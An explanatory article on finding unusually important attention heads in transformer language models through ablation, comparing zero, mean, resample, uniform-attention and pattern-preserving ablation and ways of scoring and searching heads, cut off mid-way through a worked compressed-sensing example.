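# Attention heads that matter far more than the rest of their layer: how ablation finds them and what it shows

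## Attention heads and what it means to remove one

An attention head is one of many small parallel units inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each head moves information from some positions in a text to others, and the largest models have thousands of heads. To find out what a particular head contributes, researchers often use ablation, which means switching the head off while the model runs and measuring how much worse the model performs. Removing most heads barely affects performance, but removing certain heads makes the model lose one ability, or nearly all of them. These heads interest people who study how trained networks compute their answers. Engineers also want to know which heads matter, because they would like to delete the ones that contribute nothing.

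### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which is the only part that moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

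Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector it works on instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

### The attention layer as a sum over heads

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters an attention layer. (Real models rescale this vector first, a step that the formulas here leave out.) Each head $h$ has four matrices of learned weights. The query matrix $W_Q^h$ and the key matrix $W_K^h$ determine which positions the head draws on:

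$$A^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

The dot product gives a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to one. The query and key vectors each have $d_h$ entries, often 64 or 128. The condition $j \le i$ restricts the head to the current token and those before it. The grid of weights is the head's attention pattern, and position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ when $A^h_{ij}$ is large.

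The value matrix $W_V^h$ and the output matrix $W_O^h$ determine what the head moves. The head takes a weighted average of the value vectors and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$o^h_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

The output of the attention layer, with $H$ heads, is the sum of these vectors:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} o^h_i$$

Most textbooks and most software write the last step differently. They stack the heads' weighted averages, here $r^0, r^1$ and so on, into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two forms are equal. Cut the large matrix into one block of columns per head, and the product separates:

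$$W_O \begin{pmatrix} r^0 \\ r^1 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix} = W_O^0 r^0 + W_O^1 r^1 + \dots$$

The stacked form runs faster on real hardware, but the sum is what makes it possible to speak of removing one head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a switch $\xi_h$ in front of each term, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \xi_h\, o^h_i$$

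Setting one switch to 0 deletes exactly one term. Zero is the simplest replacement for the head's output, but others are possible. The other heads in the layer are unaffected, because they all take the same $x$ as input and none uses another's output. But the MLP of the same layer and every later layer receive a changed residual stream, so their outputs change too. An ablation experiment therefore measures the effect of removing the head together with all the later changes this causes.

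### Numbering, shared keys and attention sinks

A head is usually written LlHh, where l is the layer and h is the head's number within that layer, so L16H21 is head 21 of layer 16. Both numbers start from zero, which makes L0H5 the sixth head of the first layer. Some papers count from one instead, so their numbers are one higher. Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128.

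In many recent models, heads in the same layer share key and value matrices. This speeds up text generation, because the model must reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and sharing leaves fewer to load. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's query heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. On T5 XXL, a text-to-text model from Google, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Each head still has its own queries, attention pattern and block of the output matrix. Its output is therefore still a separate term in the sum, and researchers can remove it without changing the keys and values that the other heads in its group use.

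Heads often put most of their weight on a token that carries little content, usually the first one in the text, and this matters for ablation. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" and reports that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in every layer except the bottom two. A common explanation, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that the softmax makes the weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus has to go somewhere.

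Surplus attention does little harm on the first token because that token's value vector is unusually small, as *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found. A head that attends to this sink therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the sink. They also found that about 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and 78% in the 405B version, give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. This is probably one reason why so many heads can be removed without visible damage. A head that had little to do on a given test may still have a function on other inputs.

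### The single-head effect

Call the intact model $M$, and let $S_T(M)$ be its score on a task $T$, where higher is better. The single-head effect of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the intact score minus the score without the head:

$$E_T(l,h) = S_T(M) - S_T(M \setminus \{h_{l,h}\})$$

A positive effect means the model does worse without the head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same comparison, with accuracy as the score, to look for task-specific heads. Removing such a head lowers accuracy on one task but has little effect on unrelated tasks.

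Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 arithmetic questions correctly, or 80%. Without L5H2 it answers 158 correctly, so the effect of L5H2 is 80 − 79 = 1 percentage point. Without L5H9 it answers 164 correctly, so the effect is −2 points because the model did slightly better. Without L5H11 it answers 50 correctly, and the effect is 55 points. The first two effects are differences of two and four questions, and could easily be chance. The third is too large to easily be chance, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model has lost the ability to do arithmetic or has stopped producing readable answers of any kind.

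An effect near zero is also ambiguous. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both does serious damage. The effect measures how much the model needs a head given what is still in place.

### The starting point in 2019

Early work on heads relied mostly on pictures of attention patterns. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how confidence in this method weakened around 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. A striking pattern therefore didn't prove that the model depended on it. Removing the head was a more direct test, and two groups working in parallel did this on a large scale that year.

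Michel and colleagues took a trained English-to-French translation model, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, without retraining, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale up to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the encoder's 96 self-attention heads (6 layers of 16), only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 raised the score. At their threshold of p < 0.01, about one of the 96 heads would be expected to appear significant by chance.

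The full table of effects lists the ablated score minus the intact one, the reverse of the effect defined above, and numbers layers and heads from one. After conversion, L0H5 has the largest effect in the encoder, at 0.53 BLEU, and L0H7 has the next largest, at 0.33. Removing any other head in that first layer changes the score by no more than 0.11 in either direction. So even here two heads mattered much more than the rest of their layer, but the most damaging single removal lowered the model's score by about 1.5%.

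Michel and colleagues then removed every head but the best one, one layer at a time. This did little damage in most layers, but the BLEU score fell by 13.56 points when they did it to the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder draws on the source sentence. They also tested BERT, an encoder-only language model with 144 heads, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Cutting any single layer of BERT down to its best head made no significant difference.

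Removing heads from all over the model at once was another matter. For this they ranked the heads by a cheap estimate of importance, the average size of the change in the model's error when the switch $\xi_h$ moves slightly:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

When heads were removed starting from the lowest-ranked, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably. Beyond that, performance fell fast. So although most heads can be removed one at a time with little effect, they can't all be removed together.

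Michel and colleagues also tested whether the same heads mattered on text from a different domain. For both models, the effects of removing each head on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They called these heads "universally" important, but both tests used the same task, so the result does not show that the heads matter for many kinds of task.

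In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used training to determine which heads to drop from smaller translation models, whose encoders have 48 heads (6 layers of 8). They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. A heavier penalty left fewer heads. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not learn to do the work of the lost heads. On a standard English-Russian news dataset, cutting the encoder to 10 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film subtitles, an easier task with short sentences, cutting it to 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25.

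When Voita and colleagues put gates on all the heads, including those in the decoder, they could remove about 60% of them with a loss of 0.24 BLEU on the news data. That is three times the share that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translation model. The models differ, but retraining probably explains much of the gap, since it lets the remaining heads take over functions from the removed ones. As the number of heads shrank, Voita and colleagues saw some that had attended to neighbouring words begin to track grammatical relations too. The extra heads also seem to have been useful during training, since a model trained from scratch with the same reduced set of heads scored 28.95 BLEU, against 29.36 for the pruned one.

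The heads that remained mostly had a recognisable function. Positional heads put their largest weight on the token directly before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation. On the news data, the best head for linking verbs to their objects found the object in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for a guess based on the usual distance between the two words. With 17 of the 48 encoder heads left, every function Voita and colleagues had identified was still present.

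They also found a head that points to the rarest words in a sentence. In each of the four models they examined, this head was in the first layer and ranked far above the other heads there. In the subtitle model, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word. This is an early example of one head standing out from the rest of its layer, though the ranking came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the network, and not from removing the head.

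Both studies dealt with translation models or BERT, which are small by present standards and differ in design from today's text generators. But the tension they exposed is still current, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes the same two findings, that heads specialise and that many can be removed. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a partial theoretical reconciliation. In its simplified attention model, which uses modified versions of the softmax, heads can be pruned until roughly one is left for each hidden feature of the data. On that account, a model has more heads than it needs, so some can be removed even though heads specialise.

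That would explain why many heads can each be removed with no noticeable effect, but it explains less well why removing a single head would ever be ruinous. In recent models, the damage can be far greater than half a BLEU point. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head lowered a model's score from 60.4% to 2.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its authors draw no conclusion from this because they had only three random heads for comparison.

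## Choosing what replaces the removed head

Removing a head means replacing its output with another vector. Researchers use zeros, the head's average output, its output on a different text, or the output it would produce if it attended equally to every token. These replacements remove different things, so the same head can look essential under one and unimportant under another.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

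Suppose a head's output has only two entries. The output is (4, 1) for half of all inputs, which we call type A, and (4, −1) for the other half, type B. Every output contains the same constant part, (4, 0), so only the varying part, (0, 1) or (0, −1), carries information about the input.

Zero ablation sets the output to (0, 0) at every position, which removes both the 4 and the ±1. It needs no other data, and it measures how well the model does when the head adds nothing.

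Mean ablation replaces the head's output on every input with the head's average output. To get this average, the researcher first runs the intact model on a set of reference texts and records the head's outputs. In the example, the average is (4, 0), so the ablation keeps the 4 and removes only the ±1. Mean ablation therefore measures how much the model depends on the head's output varying with the input.

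Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output it produced on another input. For a type A input, a random draw gives (4, 1) half the time, which changes nothing, and (4, −1) the other half, which gives the later layers the wrong information. The method measures how much it matters that the head responded to this input rather than another. Researchers can also choose the other input so that it differs from the original in only one respect.

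| Replacement | Output on type A (intact: (4, 1)) | Output on type B (intact: (4, −1)) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 17 |
| Mean | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |
| Resample, random | (4, 1) or (4, −1) | (4, 1) or (4, −1) | 2 |

The last column follows a general rule. Let $\mu$ be the head's average output and $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of its outputs from $\mu$. Then the average squared changes are

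$$\text{zero: } \|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2.$$

Resampling changes the head's output twice as much as mean ablation does, because the original output and its replacement both vary around the same average. In the example, $\|\mu\|^2$ is 16 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so nearly all of the change under zero ablation comes from removing that average.

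The damage depends on what the later layers do with the vector, so a bigger change to it doesn't always do more harm. Suppose a later layer produces "yes" when the second entry is positive and "no" when it is negative, but works only while the first entry is above 3. Under zero ablation, it stops working on every input. Under mean ablation, it still works, but the second entry no longer varies with the input, so its answers are no better than chance. Under random resampling, it gives the wrong answer half the time, and if the replacement always comes from the opposite type of input, it is wrong every time. A researcher who ran only zero ablation couldn't tell whether the model failed because it lost the information in the second entry or the constant in the first.

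### Uniform-attention ablation

In uniform-attention ablation the head keeps its value and output matrices, but it no longer selects among tokens. If $n_i$ is the number of tokens up to and including position $i$, each of them gets the weight $1/n_i$:

$$\tilde{o}^h_i = W_O^h \, \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j \le i} W_V^h x_j$$

The head still adds to the residual stream, but its output is now an average over the text so far. The method therefore measures how much the model depends on where the head attends.

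The result of uniform attention depends on the other tokens in the text. Suppose the head in the example attends to one of two earlier tokens, which contribute (4, 1) and (4, −1). Uniform attention over these two gives (4, 0), the same as mean ablation. If a third token contributes (0, 0), as an attention sink roughly does, the output shrinks to about (2.7, 0).

Uniform attention can also make a head more active. If a head normally gives 90% of its attention to the sink in a text of 1,000 tokens, uniform attention raises the combined weight on the other 999 tokens from 10% to 99.9%. Those tokens' contributions may partly cancel out, but a head that was adding almost nothing may now add a good deal.

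### Inputs unlike those seen in training

During training, each layer adapts to the residual streams that earlier layers produce. An ablation can give a layer an input unlike any it received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the head's information. In the example, (0, 0) is more than 4 units from any output of the head, so zero ablation is the method most likely to cause this problem.

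But zero is a normal output for some heads. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, for example, adds almost nothing most of the time. For such a head, the average may be a less natural replacement than zero, since it would add a faint apostrophe signal at every position.

Mean ablation usually stays closer to the head's normal outputs, but the mean may be a value the head never produces, such as the average (4, 0), which lies between the two real outputs. Resampling always inserts a real output, but its combination with the rest of the residual stream may be new. For instance, the later layers might receive a signal for an apostrophe in a sentence that has none. Uniform attention can also produce unusual outputs, particularly in heads that normally concentrate on one or two tokens.

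Mean ablation also requires choosing which texts to average over and whether to use a single average or a separate one for each position. Both choices can change the result. Anything the texts all share stays in the average. Heads often behave differently at the first token, which has nothing before it to attend to, so a single average mixes that position with the rest.

### A disagreement in Gemma-2-2B

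In a 2026 forum post, an independent experimenter described how the choice between zero and mean ablation had reversed a finding in an experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. To get something to measure, the experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a combination of "features". It had about 16,000 features, with 100 active at a time.

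One feature, F15289, activated when a word or phrase appeared a second time, which suggested a link with induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The experimenter ran the model on 2,000 artificial sequences of the form A B … A, ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, and recorded the change in the feature's activity.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
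|---|---|---|
| L12H3 | −57% | +7% |
| L12H0 | −19% | +4% |
| L12H6 | −12% | +1% |
| L12H2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero-ablating L12H3 has a much larger effect than zero-ablating any of the other heads, and the experimenter had half-drafted a write-up that presented it as the head responsible for the feature. Under mean ablation, that effect disappears. The largest change then comes from ablating L12H2, and it is in the opposite direction.

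The experimenter thinks the model reacted unpredictably because no head output exactly zero during training. That may be right, but the two-entry example suggests that L12H3 may instead have a constant part that the feature needs. In that case, the 57% fall reflects a real contribution, though not one that varies between sequences.

The choice of reference texts also matters. The averages came from the same kind of sequences as the test, all of which contained a repeat. If L12H3 signals that a token has occurred before, some of that signal would remain in the average. Averages from ordinary text would contain less of it and might give a different result. The mean-ablation result therefore shows only that replacing the head's output with its average on these sequences did not weaken the feature. L12H3 could still be involved in repetition.

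The two methods did agree on another feature in the same layer, one that responds to parallel or repeated phrasing. Ablating L12H6 reduced this feature's activity by about 30% with either method. L12H6 was also the head with the largest effect on the model's accuracy at completing the sequences. These results come from one layer of one model, the effect sizes come from a single training run of the autoencoder, and the experimenter did not try resample ablation.

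### Agreement for five mathematics heads

The choice made much less difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Its authors search for task-specific heads with zero ablation throughout, but they repeated one experiment with averages. They removed five mathematics heads together from Llama 3.1 8B and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation over four random seeds:

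| Test | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General language benchmarks | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

About 90% of the damage to mathematics performance remains when the heads keep their average output, so most of the damage must come from losing the part of the output that varies with the question.

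This fits what is known about two mathematics heads in the model. According to earlier work the paper cites, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. Those numbers change from one question to the next, so an average over many questions helps little in answering any one of them.

The agreement has limits. The paper picked these five heads because zeroing them did damage, which probably biases the comparison towards zero ablation, and a search with averages might have found other heads. The paper also replaced all five at once, so the two methods could still disagree about any one of them. It doesn't specify which texts the averages came from.

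The experiments also measured different outcomes. Accuracy on GSM8K depends on everything the model does up to the final answer, while the Gemma experiment tracked one internal feature in the same layer as the heads. Two examples can't establish how often zero and mean ablation disagree, but they show that the answer for one head doesn't carry over to another.

### Keeping later attention patterns fixed

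A head can affect the model's answer in two ways. Its output to the residual stream can contribute to the prediction, and the head can also change where later heads attend. None of the ablations described so far separates these two effects.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers and carried out more than 50,000 head ablations. One of their methods, pattern-preserving ablation, separates the two effects by running the model twice on the same text. In the first run the model is intact, and the researcher saves every head's attention pattern. In the second run the researcher sets one head's output to zero and makes all later heads use their saved patterns. A later head $g$ then outputs

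$$o^g_i = W_O^g \sum_{j \le i} A^{g,\,\text{saved}}_{ij}\, W_V^g x'_j,$$

where $x'_j$ is the residual stream after the ablation. The later head attends to the same tokens as before, but what it picks up from them can change.

The two heads behind induction show why the choice of replacement matters. In a text that contains the name "Nadia Okafor" once and later repeats "Nadia", a head in an earlier layer adds information to the position of "Okafor" that the previous token was "Nadia". At the second "Nadia", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next token.

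If a researcher zeroes the earlier head in the ordinary way, the induction head can no longer find "Okafor" and the prediction gets worse. If the attention patterns are preserved, the induction head still attends to "Okafor" and can copy it, so the earlier head seems to matter much less. The difference between the two results measures how much of the earlier head's effect passes through later attention patterns. Zeroing the induction head should hurt the prediction by a similar amount under both methods, as long as few later heads depend on it to decide where to attend.

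Freezing the attention patterns also prevents one kind of self-repair, in which later heads compensate for the removed head by attending to different positions. But it combines attention patterns from one run with a residual stream from another, and the intact model might never produce that combination.

### A mask that doesn't switch the head off

Programs often stop a head from attending to a token by giving that token a very large negative score before the softmax. Language models hide later tokens in a text the same way. This method works because the other scores stay at ordinary values. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and −10⁹, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

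It is tempting to switch off a whole head by giving every token a score of −10⁹, but this doesn't work. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting the same number $C$ from all of them changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_j - C}}{\sum_k e^{s_k - C}} = \frac{e^{-C}\,e^{s_j}}{e^{-C}\sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Three scores of −10⁹ therefore give the same weights as three scores of 0, one third each. Rounding doesn't change this, because standard software subtracts the largest score before calculating the exponentials. The head still adds an average over all the tokens it can attend to, so this is uniform-attention ablation, not zero ablation.

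Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, makes the same point about the softmax in general. As all $k$ scores go to minus infinity, each weight goes to $1/k$ and not to zero, so a head can't abstain. He proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Unlike the standard softmax, this version lets all the weights go to zero together, so a mask of −10⁹ on every token would silence the head.

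In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) masked retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a text, and "retrieval-transition heads", which link information in one language to output in another. Their formula replaces all of a head's scores with −10⁹ before the softmax. They write that the attention probabilities then "approach zero", but a standard softmax would make them uniform because the scores are all equal.

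The program also has to overwrite all the scores before it hides later tokens. Otherwise, the head's average will include tokens it should not have access to yet.

The formula alone doesn't establish what the program did. Patel and colleagues say they follow an earlier study of retrieval heads. The documentation for that study's code, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a page in an index of open-source software, mentions masking the head in the attention matrix, or masking its query when the program uses a faster attention routine. Setting the attention weights to zero after the softmax would make the head's output zero. Setting the query to zero would instead make every score zero, so the attention would again be uniform. It is therefore unclear whether the masked heads in the 2026 study had zero output or attended uniformly.

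The study's main comparison holds either way. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, masking 25 retrieval-transition heads lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.7% to 6.7%, while masking 25 random heads lowered it only to 52.0%. The study presumably masked both sets the same way, so the retrieval-transition heads matter more than random ones.

If the masked heads were attending uniformly instead of being silenced, part of the drop in performance could come from the averages they added to the residual stream, and the model might do better with the heads switched off altogether. Researchers can catch this error by checking that each masked head outputs exactly zero at every position during the ablated run.

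### Matching the replacement to the claim

Zero ablation suits claims about deleting a head, because an engineer who removes a head to save computation leaves nothing in its place. If mean ablation does much less damage, the engineer can delete the head and add its average output as a fixed vector, which takes very little computation.

A researcher needs mean or resample ablation to claim that a head supplies information about the input, because both leave the head's constant part largely in place. Mean ablation works well for a whole dataset if the researcher reports which texts the average came from. Resampling is better for claims about one piece of information. For example, to test whether a head carries the first number in a sum, a researcher can run "12 + 7 =" but replace the head's output with its output from "45 + 7 =". If the model's answer moves from 19 towards 52, the head carries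 that number, which a fall in accuracy alone wouldn't show.

Uniform attention is the right test of whether the model needs a head to attend to particular tokens. Pattern-preserving ablation helps test whether a head works by changing where later heads attend.

Zero ablation is a convenient way to search through hundreds of heads because it needs no reference texts. But any head that stands out should be tested again, with its average output in place of zeros, before anyone describes what it does. If the damage remains, as it did for the five mathematics heads, the model needs the part of the head's output that varies with the input. If the damage disappears, as it did for L12H3, the model may rely on a constant output from the head, or the zeros themselves may disrupt the model. In that case, the zero-ablation result doesn't support the claim that the head performs the task.

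## Measuring the damage for every head in the model

The simplest way to find the heads that matter most is a full scan, which measures the single-head effect of every head. As Kadem and Zheng point out, scanning a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ evaluations. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1,024, plus one for the intact model.

### The cost of a full scan

The compute needed for one evaluation depends on the test. If the test has 100 mathematics problems, the model has to write 100 solutions for every head, or 102,400 for all 1,024 heads. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128 heads, so scanning it requires about 1.6 million solutions, and each one takes far more compute to generate.

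Scores that don't require the model to generate text are faster to compute, since the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. Removing a head from layer 20 also changes nothing in layers 0 to 19, so a program can save their output from the intact run and recompute only from layer 20 onward. Over a full scan, this saves about half the computation.

A full scan tests each head with all the others in place. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues compare it with a greedy search, which switches off the head whose removal does the most damage, scans the remaining heads again, and repeats this until it has removed five. The greedy search takes about 5,120 evaluations for Llama 3.1 8B, but its later rounds can reveal heads that had been compensating for those already removed. On GSM8K, both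 searches ranked L16H21 and L15H13 highest, but only L0H28 appeared in both sets among the other three heads. Removing the greedy set lowered accuracy by 55.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the full scan's set.

### Accuracy, log-probability and loss

People usually care about accuracy because it measures how often the model is right, but it is coarse. With 100 questions, it can change only in steps of one percentage point, so many heads tie.

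The log-probability of the correct answer changes continuously. To calculate it, the researcher gives the model the question and the correct answer, then reads off the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. If removing one head lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.41. If removing another head lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the model answers wrongly, although the log-probability falls by only 0.04.

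Loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over a chosen set of tokens $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss can be measured on only the answer tokens or on every token of an ordinary text. Higher loss is worse, so a head's effect is the loss with the head ablated minus the loss with it intact. Pruning studies often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

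Measuring log-probability or loss takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate text, but it misses some failures. The supplied text always contains the correct earlier tokens, so the researcher won't see a damaged model start making mistakes halfway through a solution or repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit.

Loss on ordinary text can also rank heads quite differently from accuracy on a task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports both scores for a transformer with 16 heads in its first layer, with zero ablation throughout:

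| Heads removed | Accuracy on the test task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| L0H0, L0H1, L0H5 and L0H7 | 0.847 | 1.802 |

Removing L0H15 lowers accuracy by almost 25 points but barely affects the loss. Predicting ordinary text takes many abilities, so losing one changes the average loss very little. A ranking by loss would place L0H15 below L0H6, which matters much less for the task. Removing the four heads in the last row raises the loss five times as much as removing L0H15, yet it doesn't reduce accuracy on the task.

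Scoring only the tokens where the model makes a particular choice gives a more specific measure, but it needs a baseline. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 1,600 heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The score was the margin by which the logit (the raw score before the softmax) of the token the model wrote exceeded those of its competitors combined. As a check, Saha Roy ran the same analysis at positions in ordinary prose, where the model wasn't choosing a code, and used a random letter as the "chosen" token. Even there, after a correction for testing so many heads, 309 heads seemed to support the letter and 282 seemed to oppose it.

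Those heads affect the model's output in general and have no special connection with diagnosis codes. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at these neutral positions from its effect at the real decisions. The same comparison between two halves of the neutral positions yielded no significant heads.

### An outlier produced by the choice of tokens

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they give a final answer. The chain of thought usually states that answer first, so scoring the final answer usually tests only whether the model can copy it.

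In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra measured how much this distorts the importance of heads in four models. Two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, were distilled, meaning they had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Mishra mean-ablated each head and recorded how much the loss rose on solutions to GSM8K problems that the model had answered correctly.

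With the chain of thought in place, the average loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036. Even the highest loss corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% per token. When Mishra deleted the chain of thought and kept the answer, the loss rose by between 1.24 and 1.65, so the answers were much harder to predict from the question alone.

Under this score, a single head accounted for 96.9% of the total measured importance in the smaller distilled model and 99.6% in the larger one. In the two ordinary models, the top head accounted for 26.0% and 59.8%.

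Such shares can be misleading because they depend on how much the other heads matter. Suppose that in a model with 784 heads, removing one head raises the answer loss by 2, while removing any other raises it by 0.00001. The first head then holds 99.6% of the importance. Suppose also that on the reasoning tokens, removing the same head again raises the loss by 2, but removing any other raises it by 0.01. The head's share falls to 20%, although removing it does as much damage as before. Copying an answer probably needs few heads, so most removals leave the answer loss near zero, and any head whose removal disrupts the model in general accounts for nearly all of the total.

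In each distilled model, however, the same head came first in all five samples of calibration texts and also when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens, so its rank was not due to chance. This fits the collapse on GSM8K after that head alone was removed. The answer-token score identified a head that matters but greatly exaggerated the gap between it and the rest. In the ordinary 1.5B model, even the top head varied between samples, with two different heads coming first.

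The distortion is more harmful further down the ranking. Mishra used each score to prune the heads it ranked least important. Pruning by the reasoning-token score halved accuracy once 40 of 336 heads were gone from the distilled 1.5B model and 44 of 336 from the ordinary one. Pruning the same number of heads by the answer-token score left accuracy lower still, by 27.6 points in the distilled model (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in the ordinary one (26.4 to 38.6). The answer-token score protected one head and put the others in a nearly arbitrary order. After pruning by this score, the models gave a readable final answer only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with over 97% after pruning by the reasoning-token score.

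The results for the 7B models are inconclusive. Using the answer-token score lowered accuracy by 20.5 points in the ordinary model and raised it by 1.1 in the distilled one, but Mishra ran only three seeds, and both intervals include zero. In the ordinary 7B model, the version with lower accuracy also had lower loss on reasoning tokens, so choosing by loss alone would have meant picking the less accurate version.

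Near-zero loss may not fully explain the damage. Mishra also pruned the 1.5B models by the loss on answer tokens with the chain of thought deleted. That loss is far from zero, yet the ranking did just as badly, with results 27.6 and 35.9 points below those from the reasoning-token score. A simpler explanation may be that a model that reasons in writing depends on heads that help it write the reasoning, and neither answer-based score measures those heads directly.

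### Removing heads in random sets

Most evaluations in the full scan test heads that turn out not to matter. Bair and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by removing several heads at once and then working out which of them caused the damage. The technique comes from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements.

Each evaluation uses a mask, which lists the heads to switch off. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if mask $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i$ be the model's accuracy under mask $i$. The method assumes that

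$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from removing head $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else. A damaging removal makes $x_j$ negative, so $x_j$ is the single-head effect with its sign reversed.

With 100 masks and 1,024 heads there are far more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many solutions would fit. Lasso regression chooses among them by adding a penalty on the total size of the effects:

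$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij} x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

Here $M$ is the number of masks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program estimates $\beta_0$ at the same time.

A small case shows how this works. Take six heads, A to F, and an intact accuracy of 80%. Four masks remove three heads each, and every head appears in two masks:

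| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| A, D, E | 50% |
| B, D, F | 80% |
| C, E, F | 80% |

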